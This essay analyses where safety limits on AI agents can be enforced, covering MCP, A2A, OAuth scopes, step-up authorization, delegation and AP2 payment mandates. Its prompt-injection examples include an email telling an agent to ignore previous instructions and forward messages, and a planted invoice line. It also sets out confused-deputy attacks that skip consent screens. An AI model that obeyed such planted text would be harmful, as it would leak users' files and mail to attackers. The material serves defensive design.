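# Should Safety Constraints on AI Agents Live in Protocols or in Models?

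## How an agent acts, and where a rule can be placed

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can take effect without a person acting on it, for example by deleting a file.

Agents reach files, mailboxes and other companies' services through shared protocols, which are published rules for the messages that programs exchange. Developers who want to limit what an agent may do have to decide where to put the limit. They can train the model not to take certain actions, have the software around the model block those actions, or have the service that receives the request refuse it. They can also write the limit into the protocol, hoping the limit will apply to every agent that uses the protocol.

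Suppose an office worker asks an agent to delete the old invoices from her firm's shared drive and email her a summary. This routine task raises nearly every issue in the debate over where safety constraints should live.

### From request to result

The language model at the center of the agent cannot delete anything itself, because it only takes in text and produces text. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes the model as stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between calls, and places the loop in ordinary code around it. That code belongs to the host, an application such as a desktop assistant or coding program that calls the model, holds its connections and passes on its tool calls. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are often on the model developer's machines, and the host sends text there and gets text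 back.

Before the model can act on the worker's request, the host has to find out which tools exist. A tool is a function that a server offers, such as searching a drive or deleting a file. The host contains a separate connector, called a client, for each server. The client for the shared drive requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts this information and the worker's request into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes.

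The model then writes a proposed tool call, probably a search for invoices to begin with. Nothing has happened outside the host yet. The host can pass the call on, refuse it, or stop and ask the worker, and a test that it applies at this point is a runtime check. If the call goes ahead, the client wraps it in a message and sends it to the server. For a deletion the message would look roughly like this, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* lays down, leaving out some required details about the client:

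```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/invoices/2017/0412.pdf" }
  }
}
```

The server checks whether this caller may delete this file, deletes it if so, and sends back a result either way. The host adds the result to the context, and the model reads it and proposes another call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or somebody stops it.

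The loop continues after a failed call. The same specification recommends that clients show the model any error from a tool's execution, such as a value out of range, so that the model can correct itself and retry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a harmless example in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). When a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, an agent filing receipts from a business trip asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. This persistence is most of what makes agents useful, but it also means that a rule has to hold against an agent that has read the refusal and is looking for another way to finish the job.

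### MCP and A2A

The message above uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents reach tools and data on servers. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the problem was that every new data source needed its own custom connection. One of the ready-made servers at launch was for Google Drive, so the invoice job is close to what the designers had in mind.

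The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. It has no sessions, and each request specifies its protocol version and what the client supports, so any copy of a server can answer it. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but a rule widely adopted in MCP would clearly reach a great deal of software.

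Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open protocol that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a client agent, which formulates a task, from a remote agent, which carries it out. The client agent chooses a partner by reading its Agent Card, a file that advertises what the remote agent can do. The two then exchange messages about the task, for days if necessary, until the remote agent returns its output.

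Google presented A2A as a complement to MCP, and one agent can use both. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs to order ingredients. It asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A, and reads the restaurant's own inventory through MCP. In the invoice job, the agent would use A2A if it handed the summary to another company's mail agent. Surapaneni and colleagues designed the protocol to work between agents that share no memory, tools or context. The worker's host could therefore see the outgoing task and the returned output, while a different model and host, which may have their own rules or none, handled the steps in between.

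The same foundation now hosts MCP and A2A, but *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) names seven other agent protocols, three of which share the abbreviation ACP. A rule in MCP does not constrain an agent that connects some other way.

### Four places for a rule

| Place | Who operates it | What a rule looks like there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | The developer that trained the model | A disposition to act or refrain, such as a tendency to ask when a request is unclear |
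| The host | The maker of the application, plus the user or employer who sets its permissions | A runtime check on each proposed call |
| The protocol | Nobody; its maintainers write it, and the makers of hosts and servers implement it | A credential, a message field or a required step |
| The server | The service that holds the resource, or whoever built a connector to it | A refusal to open or delete certain files, or a cap on the number of calls |

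A rule in the first row is a model-level constraint and a rule in the third is a protocol-level constraint, though the rows are less distinct than they look.

The host's operator can add an instruction to the model's context, such as "never delete a file without asking", but only the model's training makes the model obey it, so the instruction is only as strong as that training. Wibowo and Polyzos also point out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and that when a conversation outgrows the limit, the host may cut the safety instructions at the beginning. An attacker can cause this with a long stretch of innocent chat. If the host's own code holds every deletion until the worker clicks a button, the rule no longer depends on what remains in the model's context. Both versions are called "guardrails", and Anthropic's account of an agent's components groups instructions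 and guardrails as the "harness", but the two versions differ greatly in how far they can be relied on.

The server row can cover two operators. The diagram that accompanies Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) shows the server and the resource behind it as separate boxes, and the server may run on the worker's laptop or somewhere on the internet. The MCP server for the firm's files may have been written by the company that stores them or by a stranger who published a connector. If a stranger wrote it, the drive's permissions still apply, but to whatever account the connector uses.

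Unlike the other three places for a rule, a protocol is a document, so it can't stop anything. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) say that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", referring to user consent, privacy and caution with tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which discusses an earlier version, also says that MCP specifies how programs communicate but doesn't enforce who may do what.

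What the specification can do is impose duties on the people who implement it, in capital letters whose force the standards world has fixed. MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from with good reason. MCP's servers MUST check the inputs to their tools and implement access controls. Its clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. So a host that deletes files without asking anybody may still conform to MCP. (The specification's front page does have a sentence that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but in lower case, and the same page gives such words their special force only in capitals.)

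The protocol can still help enforce rules, because its format determines what information is available to the programs that handle a message. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a request over the web carries the tool's name in a header, the part of the message that machines read first. A firm that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway could block every call to `delete_file` by that name alone. MCP also lets a client use OAuth, a web standard, to present an access token that shows the server what the client may do. In both cases another program refuses the request, using information that the protocol puts in a predictable place.

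### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because the worker's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of each invoice all reach the model as text in the same context, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching a user's inbox reads an email containing an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, which a vulnerable model might do.

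The attacker doesn't need a password for this, only a way to get text to the agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists customer support tickets, emails and issue trackers as sources through which outsiders can send such instructions. Invoices are another such source, since almost anyone can send a firm one.

Least privilege is the principle that an actor should hold only the authority its task needs. An agent clearing out invoices needs to read and delete files in one folder and send mail to one person. If it can do nothing else, any damage it does when confused or hijacked is limited to that folder and that person's mailbox. MCP's architecture applies the same principle to information. A server gets only the context it needs, the full conversation stays with the host, and one server cannot look into another.

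But somebody has to know in advance what access the task needs. The worker may not know which folders the old invoices are in, and finding out is part of the job she wanted to hand over. If she grants too little access, the agent keeps coming back to ask for more, and I suspect most people respond by granting too much.

### Three ways the invoice job can go wrong

Suppose that the firm's drive also holds contracts and payroll files, and that the worker did not say how old "old" is.

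- **The agent opens payroll files.** A search for payments turns up a salary spreadsheet, and the agent reads it to see whether it is an invoice. It deletes nothing, but the salaries are now in the model's context and could find their way into the summary.
- **The agent deletes a current contract.** Someone saved the contract in the invoice folder under a name like `supplier_2017.pdf`. The agent is allowed to delete files in that folder, and it believes that it is doing what the worker asked.
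- **The agent obeys an instruction planted in an invoice.** A line in small print tells whoever processes the document to send copies of the folder to an outside address. Sending email is part of the job, so the agent already has a tool for it.

Each of these uses a tool the agent has a legitimate reason to have. They differ in what someone would need to know to catch them: whose files are involved, what a document is for, or where an instruction came from.

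### What the dispute is about

Hardly anyone proposes relying on a single layer. Anthropic trains its models to recognize injections, monitors traffic for attacks, hires outsiders to try to break its systems, and lets users set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. It says that even together these measures are no guarantee. Wibowo and Polyzos likewise divide responsibility between the model's provider and the agent's builder, with external checks in case the model fails.

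The disagreement is over which layer should provide the guarantee against an error. A layer provides that guarantee if the error cannot happen as long as the layer works, whatever the other layers do. A model that resists 99 of every 100 planted instructions is well worth having because it makes a leak less likely, but it cannot rule one out. A server that refuses to open its payroll folder for a particular caller does provide a guarantee, but only for that folder on that server.

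Anthropic argues that open protocols let engineers design security properties into the infrastructure once instead of patching each deployment. MCP's maintainers, as quoted above, leave enforcement to whoever implements the protocol. Both can be right if the protocol supplies the means and other programs do the enforcing, but then a guarantee "in the protocol" is only as reliable as the least reliable host or server that has to enforce it. The question for each error (the payroll files, the contract and the planted instruction) is therefore which layer could make it impossible, and how much useful work that would block.

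## Authorization scopes: limiting what an agent can reach

A server can refuse to open the payroll folder for a particular caller only if it can check what that caller is allowed to do. On the web, programs usually handle this with OAuth, a standard maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lets people give one program limited access to their account on another without sharing their password. In a draft charter for its OAuth working group, the IETF (2026) gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users let a printing service fetch their private pictures without giving it control of their accounts.

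MCP uses OAuth instead of a scheme of its own, and so inherits both its strengths and its blind spots.

### OAuth's four roles

The resource owner is the person whose files would be accessed, here the office worker. The client is the program that requests access on her behalf, which in MCP is the connector inside the host. The resource server, here the MCP server for the firm's drive, holds the files and decides whether to allow each request. The authorization server requests the owner's consent and issues access tokens. It may belong to the drive's provider or be the firm's own login system.

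An access token comes with scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Many tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares these to cash because anyone who steals one can often use it.

The model proposes a call, the client attaches the token, and the server checks the call against the token's scopes. The model has no part in that check, so a model hijacked by instructions in an invoice can propose any call but can't change what the token permits.

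### From a refusal to a token

*Authorization*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, sets out how a client gets its first token. Suppose the worker's host has never connected to the firm's drive.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401 and a header that gives the address of a metadata file. The header should also name the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`.
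2. The client fetches the metadata file, which lists the authorization servers that the drive trusts. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata to learn where to send its requests.
3. The client identifies itself. The assistant and the drive may never have met before, so the preferred method is a client ID that is itself a web address, where the authorization server finds a description of the client.
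4. The client opens the worker's browser at the authorization server. Its request lists the scopes it wants and contains a `resource` parameter that names the drive's MCP server. The worker logs in and approves.
5. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. To do so it must produce a secret whose hash it sent in step 4, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
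6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request as well.
7. The server checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

The worker consents only in step 4. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the worker did not foresee. The IETF Internet-Draft *Authorization use cases* (2026) traces this to OAuth's original assumption that a person at the screen approves a fixed set of permissions at the start.

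How much access a user approves depends partly on whether the server's 401 response names the scopes the client needs. If it names none, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback on the ground that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough about the server to choose, so the authorization server and the user should decide. The fallback respects least privilege if the list is short. But the same document identifies publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and if a server does this, a client that follows the rules requests them all.

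### Step-up: how permissions accumulate

The agent now holds `files:read` and has found the old invoices. When it tries to delete the first one, the server replies roughly like this (leaving out the address of the metadata file):

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="files:write",
                  error_description="Deleting a file needs write permission"
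```

The client should then return to the authorization server for a token with more scopes, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It requests the union of the scopes it has requested before and the scopes in the refusal. If R₀ is the set it requested at first and Cₖ is the set that the server demands in its kth refusal, then

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ ∪ Cₖ, and therefore Rₖ = R₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

In the invoice job this might run as follows (`files:share` is invented for the example):

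| What the agent tries | What the server demands | What the client requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for invoices | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Delete an invoice | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Create a link to the summary | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` |

A set built from unions can't shrink, so the agent can still delete files after the last invoice is gone. It can do so even during unrelated work in the afternoon, as long as the client keeps the token or can renew it.

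The union matters because a server may name only the scopes for the current operation, without tracking what the client held before. A client that requested only those scopes would, for example, gain permission to write but lose permission to read. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) presents keeping earlier scopes as a clarification for long-running work, together with guidance on refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens therefore limit the misuse of a stolen token, but they don't take permissions away from the agent.

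The union includes every scope the client has requested, whether or not it received them. If the worker declines `files:share`, the next step-up request includes it again. Servers can also enlarge the union, because the Model Context Protocol recommends that when they refuse a request, they also list related scopes that are commonly used together, to spare the user repeated prompts. A worker who reads the screen may refuse the request, and the authorization server may issue fewer scopes than the client requested.

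Step-up authorization is still much better than granting every permission at the start, because an agent that only searches never receives permission to delete. But an attempted operation is enough to trigger a request for more permission, and a planted instruction can make the agent attempt one. The refusal and consent screen would look the same as if the worker had asked for the operation. Dissanayaka concludes that something outside OAuth has to check whether an escalation matches what the user intended.

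### What scopes can and can't stop in the invoice job

Scopes can make the payroll error impossible. If the token's scope covers only the invoice folder, say `invoices:read`, the server won't open the salary spreadsheet, even if the model misidentifies the file. But MCP doesn't supply a catalogue of scopes, so the server's designer determines how narrowly an agent's access can be limited. The specification's example, `files:read`, would also cover the payroll files if the drive's makers applied it to the whole drive and the worker is allowed to open them.

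Real catalogues don't always offer an obvious smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) uses Google's published tables for 517 of its APIs. The tables list the scopes that authorize each operation, and developers can choose any one of them. MCP requires servers to recognize when a broad scope includes a narrower one, but two scopes may each permit an operation without either including the other. For example, if an agent needs to delete a file, one scope might allow reading and deleting in a single folder while another allows deleting anywhere but no reading, and the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to choose.

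A correctly placed authorization boundary holds even when the model is compromised. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested this in a local experiment by replaying the same requests under different credentials. With broad credentials, 1,649 of the sampled requests outside the task's scope went through. With three kinds of scoped credential, none did. Because the requests were the same, the difference came from the credentials, not from better decisions by the model. A working check should produce this result, and the paper limits its conclusion to the boundary it tested, between permitted and forbidden actions on particular resources. It also reports low utility in a smaller test on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, so it remains unclear how much ordinary work an agent can finish under tight scopes.

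Narrowing the scope by folder or by action would not protect the contract, `supplier_2017.pdf`, without also blocking deletions the worker wanted. `files:write` permits the agent to delete the contract, and so would a scope limited to deleting files in the invoice folder, because someone saved the contract there.

Another Internet-Draft, the IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), describes the general problem. Every token can be valid and every request in scope while nothing checks that the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. The draft proposes that the client submit a structured description of the task, with its goal, resources and constraints, from which the authorization server works out the authority the task needs. That could remove the agent's permission to delete once the task is over. It wouldn't save the contract, because the agent deletes it during the approved task, mistaking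 it for an old invoice.

The planted instruction needs two permissions that the agent legitimately has, reading invoices and sending mail. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses almost the same case to show that a token authorizing both doesn't prohibit combining them to send confidential data to an outsider. In the invoice job, the two permissions would probably be in separate tokens for separate servers, so neither server would receive both requests. If the mail server offered a scope limited to one named recipient, that would prevent the leak by email. Otherwise, something has to monitor the whole session. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, the Bounded Agents design does this by keeping a history of the session and rejecting prohibited combinations of actions. This check belongs in the host or in a gateway that handles all the calls.

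### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. MCP servers could easily become confused deputies because many of them stand between the client and another service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81 of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers that could be fully tested were themselves OAuth clients of another service.

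Suppose the firm's drive and a free PDF converter both accept tokens from the same authorization server. The worker connects her agent to the converter, whose dishonest operator presents the agent's token to the drive. If the drive checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired, the operator can use the worker's access to the drive.

The defense is the `resource` parameter, which tells the authorization server which MCP server the token is for. The authorization server records that destination in the token as its audience, and the drive then rejects a token whose audience is the converter. MCP requires clients to send the parameter and MCP servers to check the audience. Yet Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the binding works only if the authorization server supports it, and that server may belong to a different organization. Without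 that support, an MCP server that follows the rules has to verify in some other way that the token is meant for it or turn the client away, which gives its operator a reason to relax the check.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to a service behind it. The server must get a separate token for that service. Otherwise the service might trust the client's token as if the MCP server had checked it, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong party.

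Binding a token to its audience doesn't stop every version of the attack. Model Context Protocol describes one in which a connector uses a single client ID at an outside service for everybody who connects through it:

1. The worker approves the connector once, and the outside service's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she did.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the connector and sends her a link that starts a new authorization.
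3. She clicks. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The connector's one-time code goes to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for a token of his own.

The token in step 4 has the correct audience, so an audience check accepts it. The connector can fix this by asking the worker to consent to each new client before sending her to the outside service.

An agent that obeys an instruction planted in an invoice is also a confused deputy. Its request comes from the right client, carries the right token and goes to the right server, so OAuth provides no basis for rejecting it.

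### When one agent delegates to another

An agent's permissions grow within a session, but they should shrink along a chain of agents. If the worker's agent asks another company's agent to mail the summary, the second agent needs permission to send one message, but not to read or delete invoices. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this principle scope attenuation, meaning that each delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions. If A₀ is the set of permissions the worker granted and Aₙ is the set the nth agent holds, the rule is A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …, so no agent can have a permission that was missing earlier in the chain.

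OAuth can already record such a chain. In token exchange, an agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, which issues a new token that names the user in one field (`sub`) and the agent in another (`act`). However, Trent (2026) observes in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that the user's identity is usually lost when an A2A handoff is followed by an MCP call, because a gateway makes the MCP call under its own service account. The agent can then do whatever that account can do, such as exporting 50,000 customer records.

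However, recording who delegated to whom doesn't reduce what each party may do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that how far permissions narrow in token exchange depends on the scope the client requests, and that a client can request and receive a broader scope than an intermediary in the chain held. An authorization server could have a policy of refusing such requests, but the token format doesn't require it to.

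The agent that holds a token also can't narrow its scope before passing it on, since OAuth lets only the authorization server do that, as *AIP* (2026) points out. The same paper points to macaroons, a kind of token from 2014 that a holder can restrict. The worker's agent could add "send to this address only" before handing the token over, and the cryptography would prevent the next agent from removing the restriction, though it couldn't ensure that the restriction was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that a model may select the initial scope, and if that scope is too broad, every later agent can inherit the excess access.

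*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that limit each stage of a delegation chain to the permissions granted by the one before. The chain has four stages: the agent's developer, its operator, an endorsing party abbreviated as GAR, and the running agent. Each stage signs a set of capabilities that must fall within the previous set, so a careless policy edit at a later stage can't restore what an earlier stage withheld, as it could in a system that relies on a policy check at the moment of action. The design is meant to stop a child agent from exceeding its parent's permissions and to stop long chains from hiding where authority came from. *InterSAGE* is a self-described positioning paper that leaves proofs and benchmarks for later, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that the design works.

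*AI Identity* points out that servers lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across hops, and signatures don't solve this problem. If deletion falls under `files:write` at one company and `documents.remove` at another, a program can't tell whether the second permission lies within the first. A2A is meant for handoffs between companies, where agents most need this check and where it is hardest to automate.

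A mail agent that follows MCP's step-up rules will respond to a 403 refusal by requesting more scopes. If it receives them, it may exceed what the worker's agent delegated. For permissions to keep narrowing with each delegation, the request would have to go back up the chain to somebody who holds the missing permission.

The OAuth working group is working on delegation but is far from settling it. Its draft charter of May 2026 includes new mechanisms for agents that act for users, including across organizations. At a meeting on 1 June, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. He argued that agents need something more capable than the `sub` and `act` fields. Dick Hardt, who was promoting a separate protocol, AAuth, doubted that OAuth has the right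 foundation. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick repairs to existing deployments from replacing infrastructure, which he thought could take nearly a decade.

One of the repairs, a specification for carrying authorization between organizations, is close to becoming a standard. DeCock (2026) reports in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the IETF's steering group has approved it. The client exchanges its token at its own authorization server for a short-lived grant, then presents the grant to the other organization's authorization server, which validates it and issues a token for use there. The other organization learns who authorized the request and what they were allowed to do. In December, Flanagan (2026) still listed identifying agents among the recurring problems at the IETF's latest meeting, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

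### How many servers ask for a token

These protections exist only on servers that require a token, and the MCP specification makes authorization "OPTIONAL". Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the flow described above. Local servers, which run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the host through standard input and output, SHOULD NOT follow it. They take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on that machine. If the worker installs a drive connector on her laptop, MCP's sequence of refusal, consent and audience check never takes place, and the agent can reach whatever the connector's stored key gives access to.

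Several teams have surveyed how remote servers authenticate their callers. Zhou and colleagues found candidate servers through security search engines and confirmed each live one by opening an MCP connection to it. Bloomberry (2026) tracked servers that companies operate for outside users. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited internet-facing servers by interacting with them.

| Study | Servers examined | No authentication | Static token or key | OAuth |
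| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| Bloomberry | 1,412 | 38.7% | not reported | not reported |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | not reported separately | not reported separately | 8.2% |

The two OAuth figures are far apart, probably because the teams found their servers in different ways, but the two figures for no authentication are close. Some servers may be open on purpose. Most of the open servers in a random sample checked by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that gave anyone who connected more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a scan from April, found 687 reachable services that advertised control over the underlying system, such as running commands. Censys read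 the tool lists but didn't try the tools, so some of these services may have been decoys or may have refused an actual call.

OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound implementation either. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and 96.6 percent had a flaw in dynamic client registration, an older way for unknown clients to sign up. Some of these flaws let an attacker register his own address to receive the one-time code. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, so the results don't generalize to every server that uses OAuth. The July version of MCP deprecates that method.

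Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, had a language model read the documentation of about 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53 percent relied on static keys or tokens and 8.5 percent on OAuth. This often-cited finding mainly concerns the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, not the ones it requires from its callers. Skverer, whose employer Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials, also found that 79 percent of servers with API keys read them from environment variables, which the specification recommends for local servers. The keys are still a security problem because they tend to last a long time and people rarely replace them.

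Whether a server requires authentication seems to depend on its host's default settings. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compared servers hosted on Smithery, a platform that puts its own OAuth gateway in front of every server, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers admitted callers without authentication, compared with 35 percent of the others. The 35 percent figure apparently rests on only seven open servers, but the Smithery result follows directly from the gateway, which requires a token whether or not the server's developer considered authorization.

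## Confirmation requirements: asking a person first

A confirmation prompt asks a person to approve an action before it happens. Scopes can't protect the contract, `supplier_2017.pdf`, but a prompt might, because the office worker would probably recognize a supplier that the firm still uses. The prompt helps only if it appears and she reads it, and a protocol has little control over either.

### What MCP asks of hosts

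The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends human approval of tool calls but doesn't require it. It states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". MCP separately recommends that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations, without defining "sensitive", and that they show users a tool's inputs before sending them, so that users can notice data going to the wrong place. A host with a stop button and no prompts arguably satisfies the first recommendation while ignoring the others.

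The maintainers could change SHOULD to MUST. A host that never asked would then violate the specification, and anyone who tested that host could find out. But the server still couldn't detect the violation, because the `tools/call` message is identical whether the worker clicked "approve", a setting approved the call for her, or the host never asked.

Adding a field for the user's approval wouldn't solve this, because the host would fill it in. A carelessly written host could set it to "yes" every time. Even a host that fills it in accurately can record only that somebody clicked, not whether the user read the file name first.

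### Elicitation: when the server asks

MCP does give servers a way to put a question to the user themselves, which it calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes, a form that the client displays and a link to a web page. Suppose the drive's server wants confirmation before it deletes the contract. It answers the `tools/call` request with a result roughly like this:

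```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Permanently delete supplier_2017.pdf?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
          },
          "required": ["confirm"]
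        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client displays the form and then sends the original call again, with the worker's response attached. The response has one of three actions: `accept` if she submitted the form, `decline` if she refused, and `cancel` if she closed it without choosing. The client MUST make clear which server is asking, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let her review her answers before it sends them. These duties are stricter than anything MCP imposes on a host's own prompts. (The choice of default matters, since clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in beforehand. A server that wrote `true` would be asking her to untick a box.)

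However, the response passes through the client, which could return `accept` without showing the form to anyone. The server also may not use elicitation unless the client has declared support for it. Without that support, the server can only refuse the deletion or carry it out unconfirmed.

The link mode is harder to fake. MCP provides it for passwords, payments and other sensitive interactions that must not pass through the client. The client shows the full address, gets the worker's consent to open it, and opens the page so that neither the client nor the model can read it. Here `accept` means only that she agreed to open the link. The server gets the outcome from its own page, and it MUST check that the same person started the request and opened the page. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into completing it.

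A drive could put its "delete" button on such a page. It could then verify that someone logged in as the worker had pressed the button, without relying on the host's report. This safeguard would fail if the agent could also operate her logged-in browser.

### A confirmation that others can check

Payments need stronger evidence because several companies have to rely on the same approval and may dispute it later. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has the user sign a mandate, a digital record of what she authorized. Its designers assume nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker.

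Suppose the worker asks her agent to buy a $199 shredder while she is at her desk. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the flow:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant writes the order into a checkout record and signs it with its own key.
2. The agent chooses a card from the worker's credential provider, for example her digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate, for the merchant, contains the signed checkout and its hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents. The Payment Mandate, for the wallet and the payment companies, states the payee, the amount and the card, and contains the same hash.
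4. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the worker both drafts. She authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has both mandates signed.
5. The wallet verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which verifies the mandate and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

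The hash holds the parts together. If C is the checkout that the merchant signed and H is the hash function, the mandates satisfy

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(C).

If a hijacked agent substitutes another checkout C′ with a price of $1,990, H(C′) won't match the hash the worker approved, so the merchant must refuse the order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to verify the signature on the Checkout Mandate and compare the mandate's hash with the checkout it sent for approval. Both checks must run in deterministic code, even if a language model runs the rest of the shop. The merchant can therefore confirm that a key it trusts approved this exact order, without trusting the agent. MCP's confirmation prompts don't give a server a comparable way to verify approval.

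The signature doesn't prove that the screen was accurate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists faithful display as a requirement for deployments. Its only assumption about the trusted surface is that no language model runs it. If that surface showed the worker $19 and signed for $199, the mandate would still pass every check.

It also matters whose key signs. In one version of AP2, the worker holds a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent gets her consent on its own screen, then signs with its own key. The merchant must then rely on the provider's statement that she agreed, much as an MCP server would have to rely on the host's statement if the protocol had an approval field. But the AP2 provider has signed its statement, so it can't easily disown it in a dispute.

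The worker may also have approved a purchase she didn't want. A seller could plant text in a catalogue that steers the agent to an inferior shredder, and she might sign for it without checking it closely. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read. They built their own testbed because they found no complete public deployment of AP2, so there is little evidence yet about how real users treat these screens.

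AP2 also lets the user approve limits in advance and then leave. In one example, the user wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The user signs an open mandate that contains these limits and the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The merchant checks both signatures and tests the order against the limits it receives. If it doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat that limit as failed, and it can ask the user to return and confirm.

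This method could also be used outside payments, as AP2's designers suggest. For example, a drive could require a signed list of files before deleting any. The signed list would show that the worker had approved the deletion of `supplier_2017.pdf`, but her approval would offer little protection if she had scrolled past the name without reading it.

### How well people review

Much of the evidence on whether people read these prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic has since moved users to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model) judges whether actions are acceptable in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

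A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.) The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

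| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
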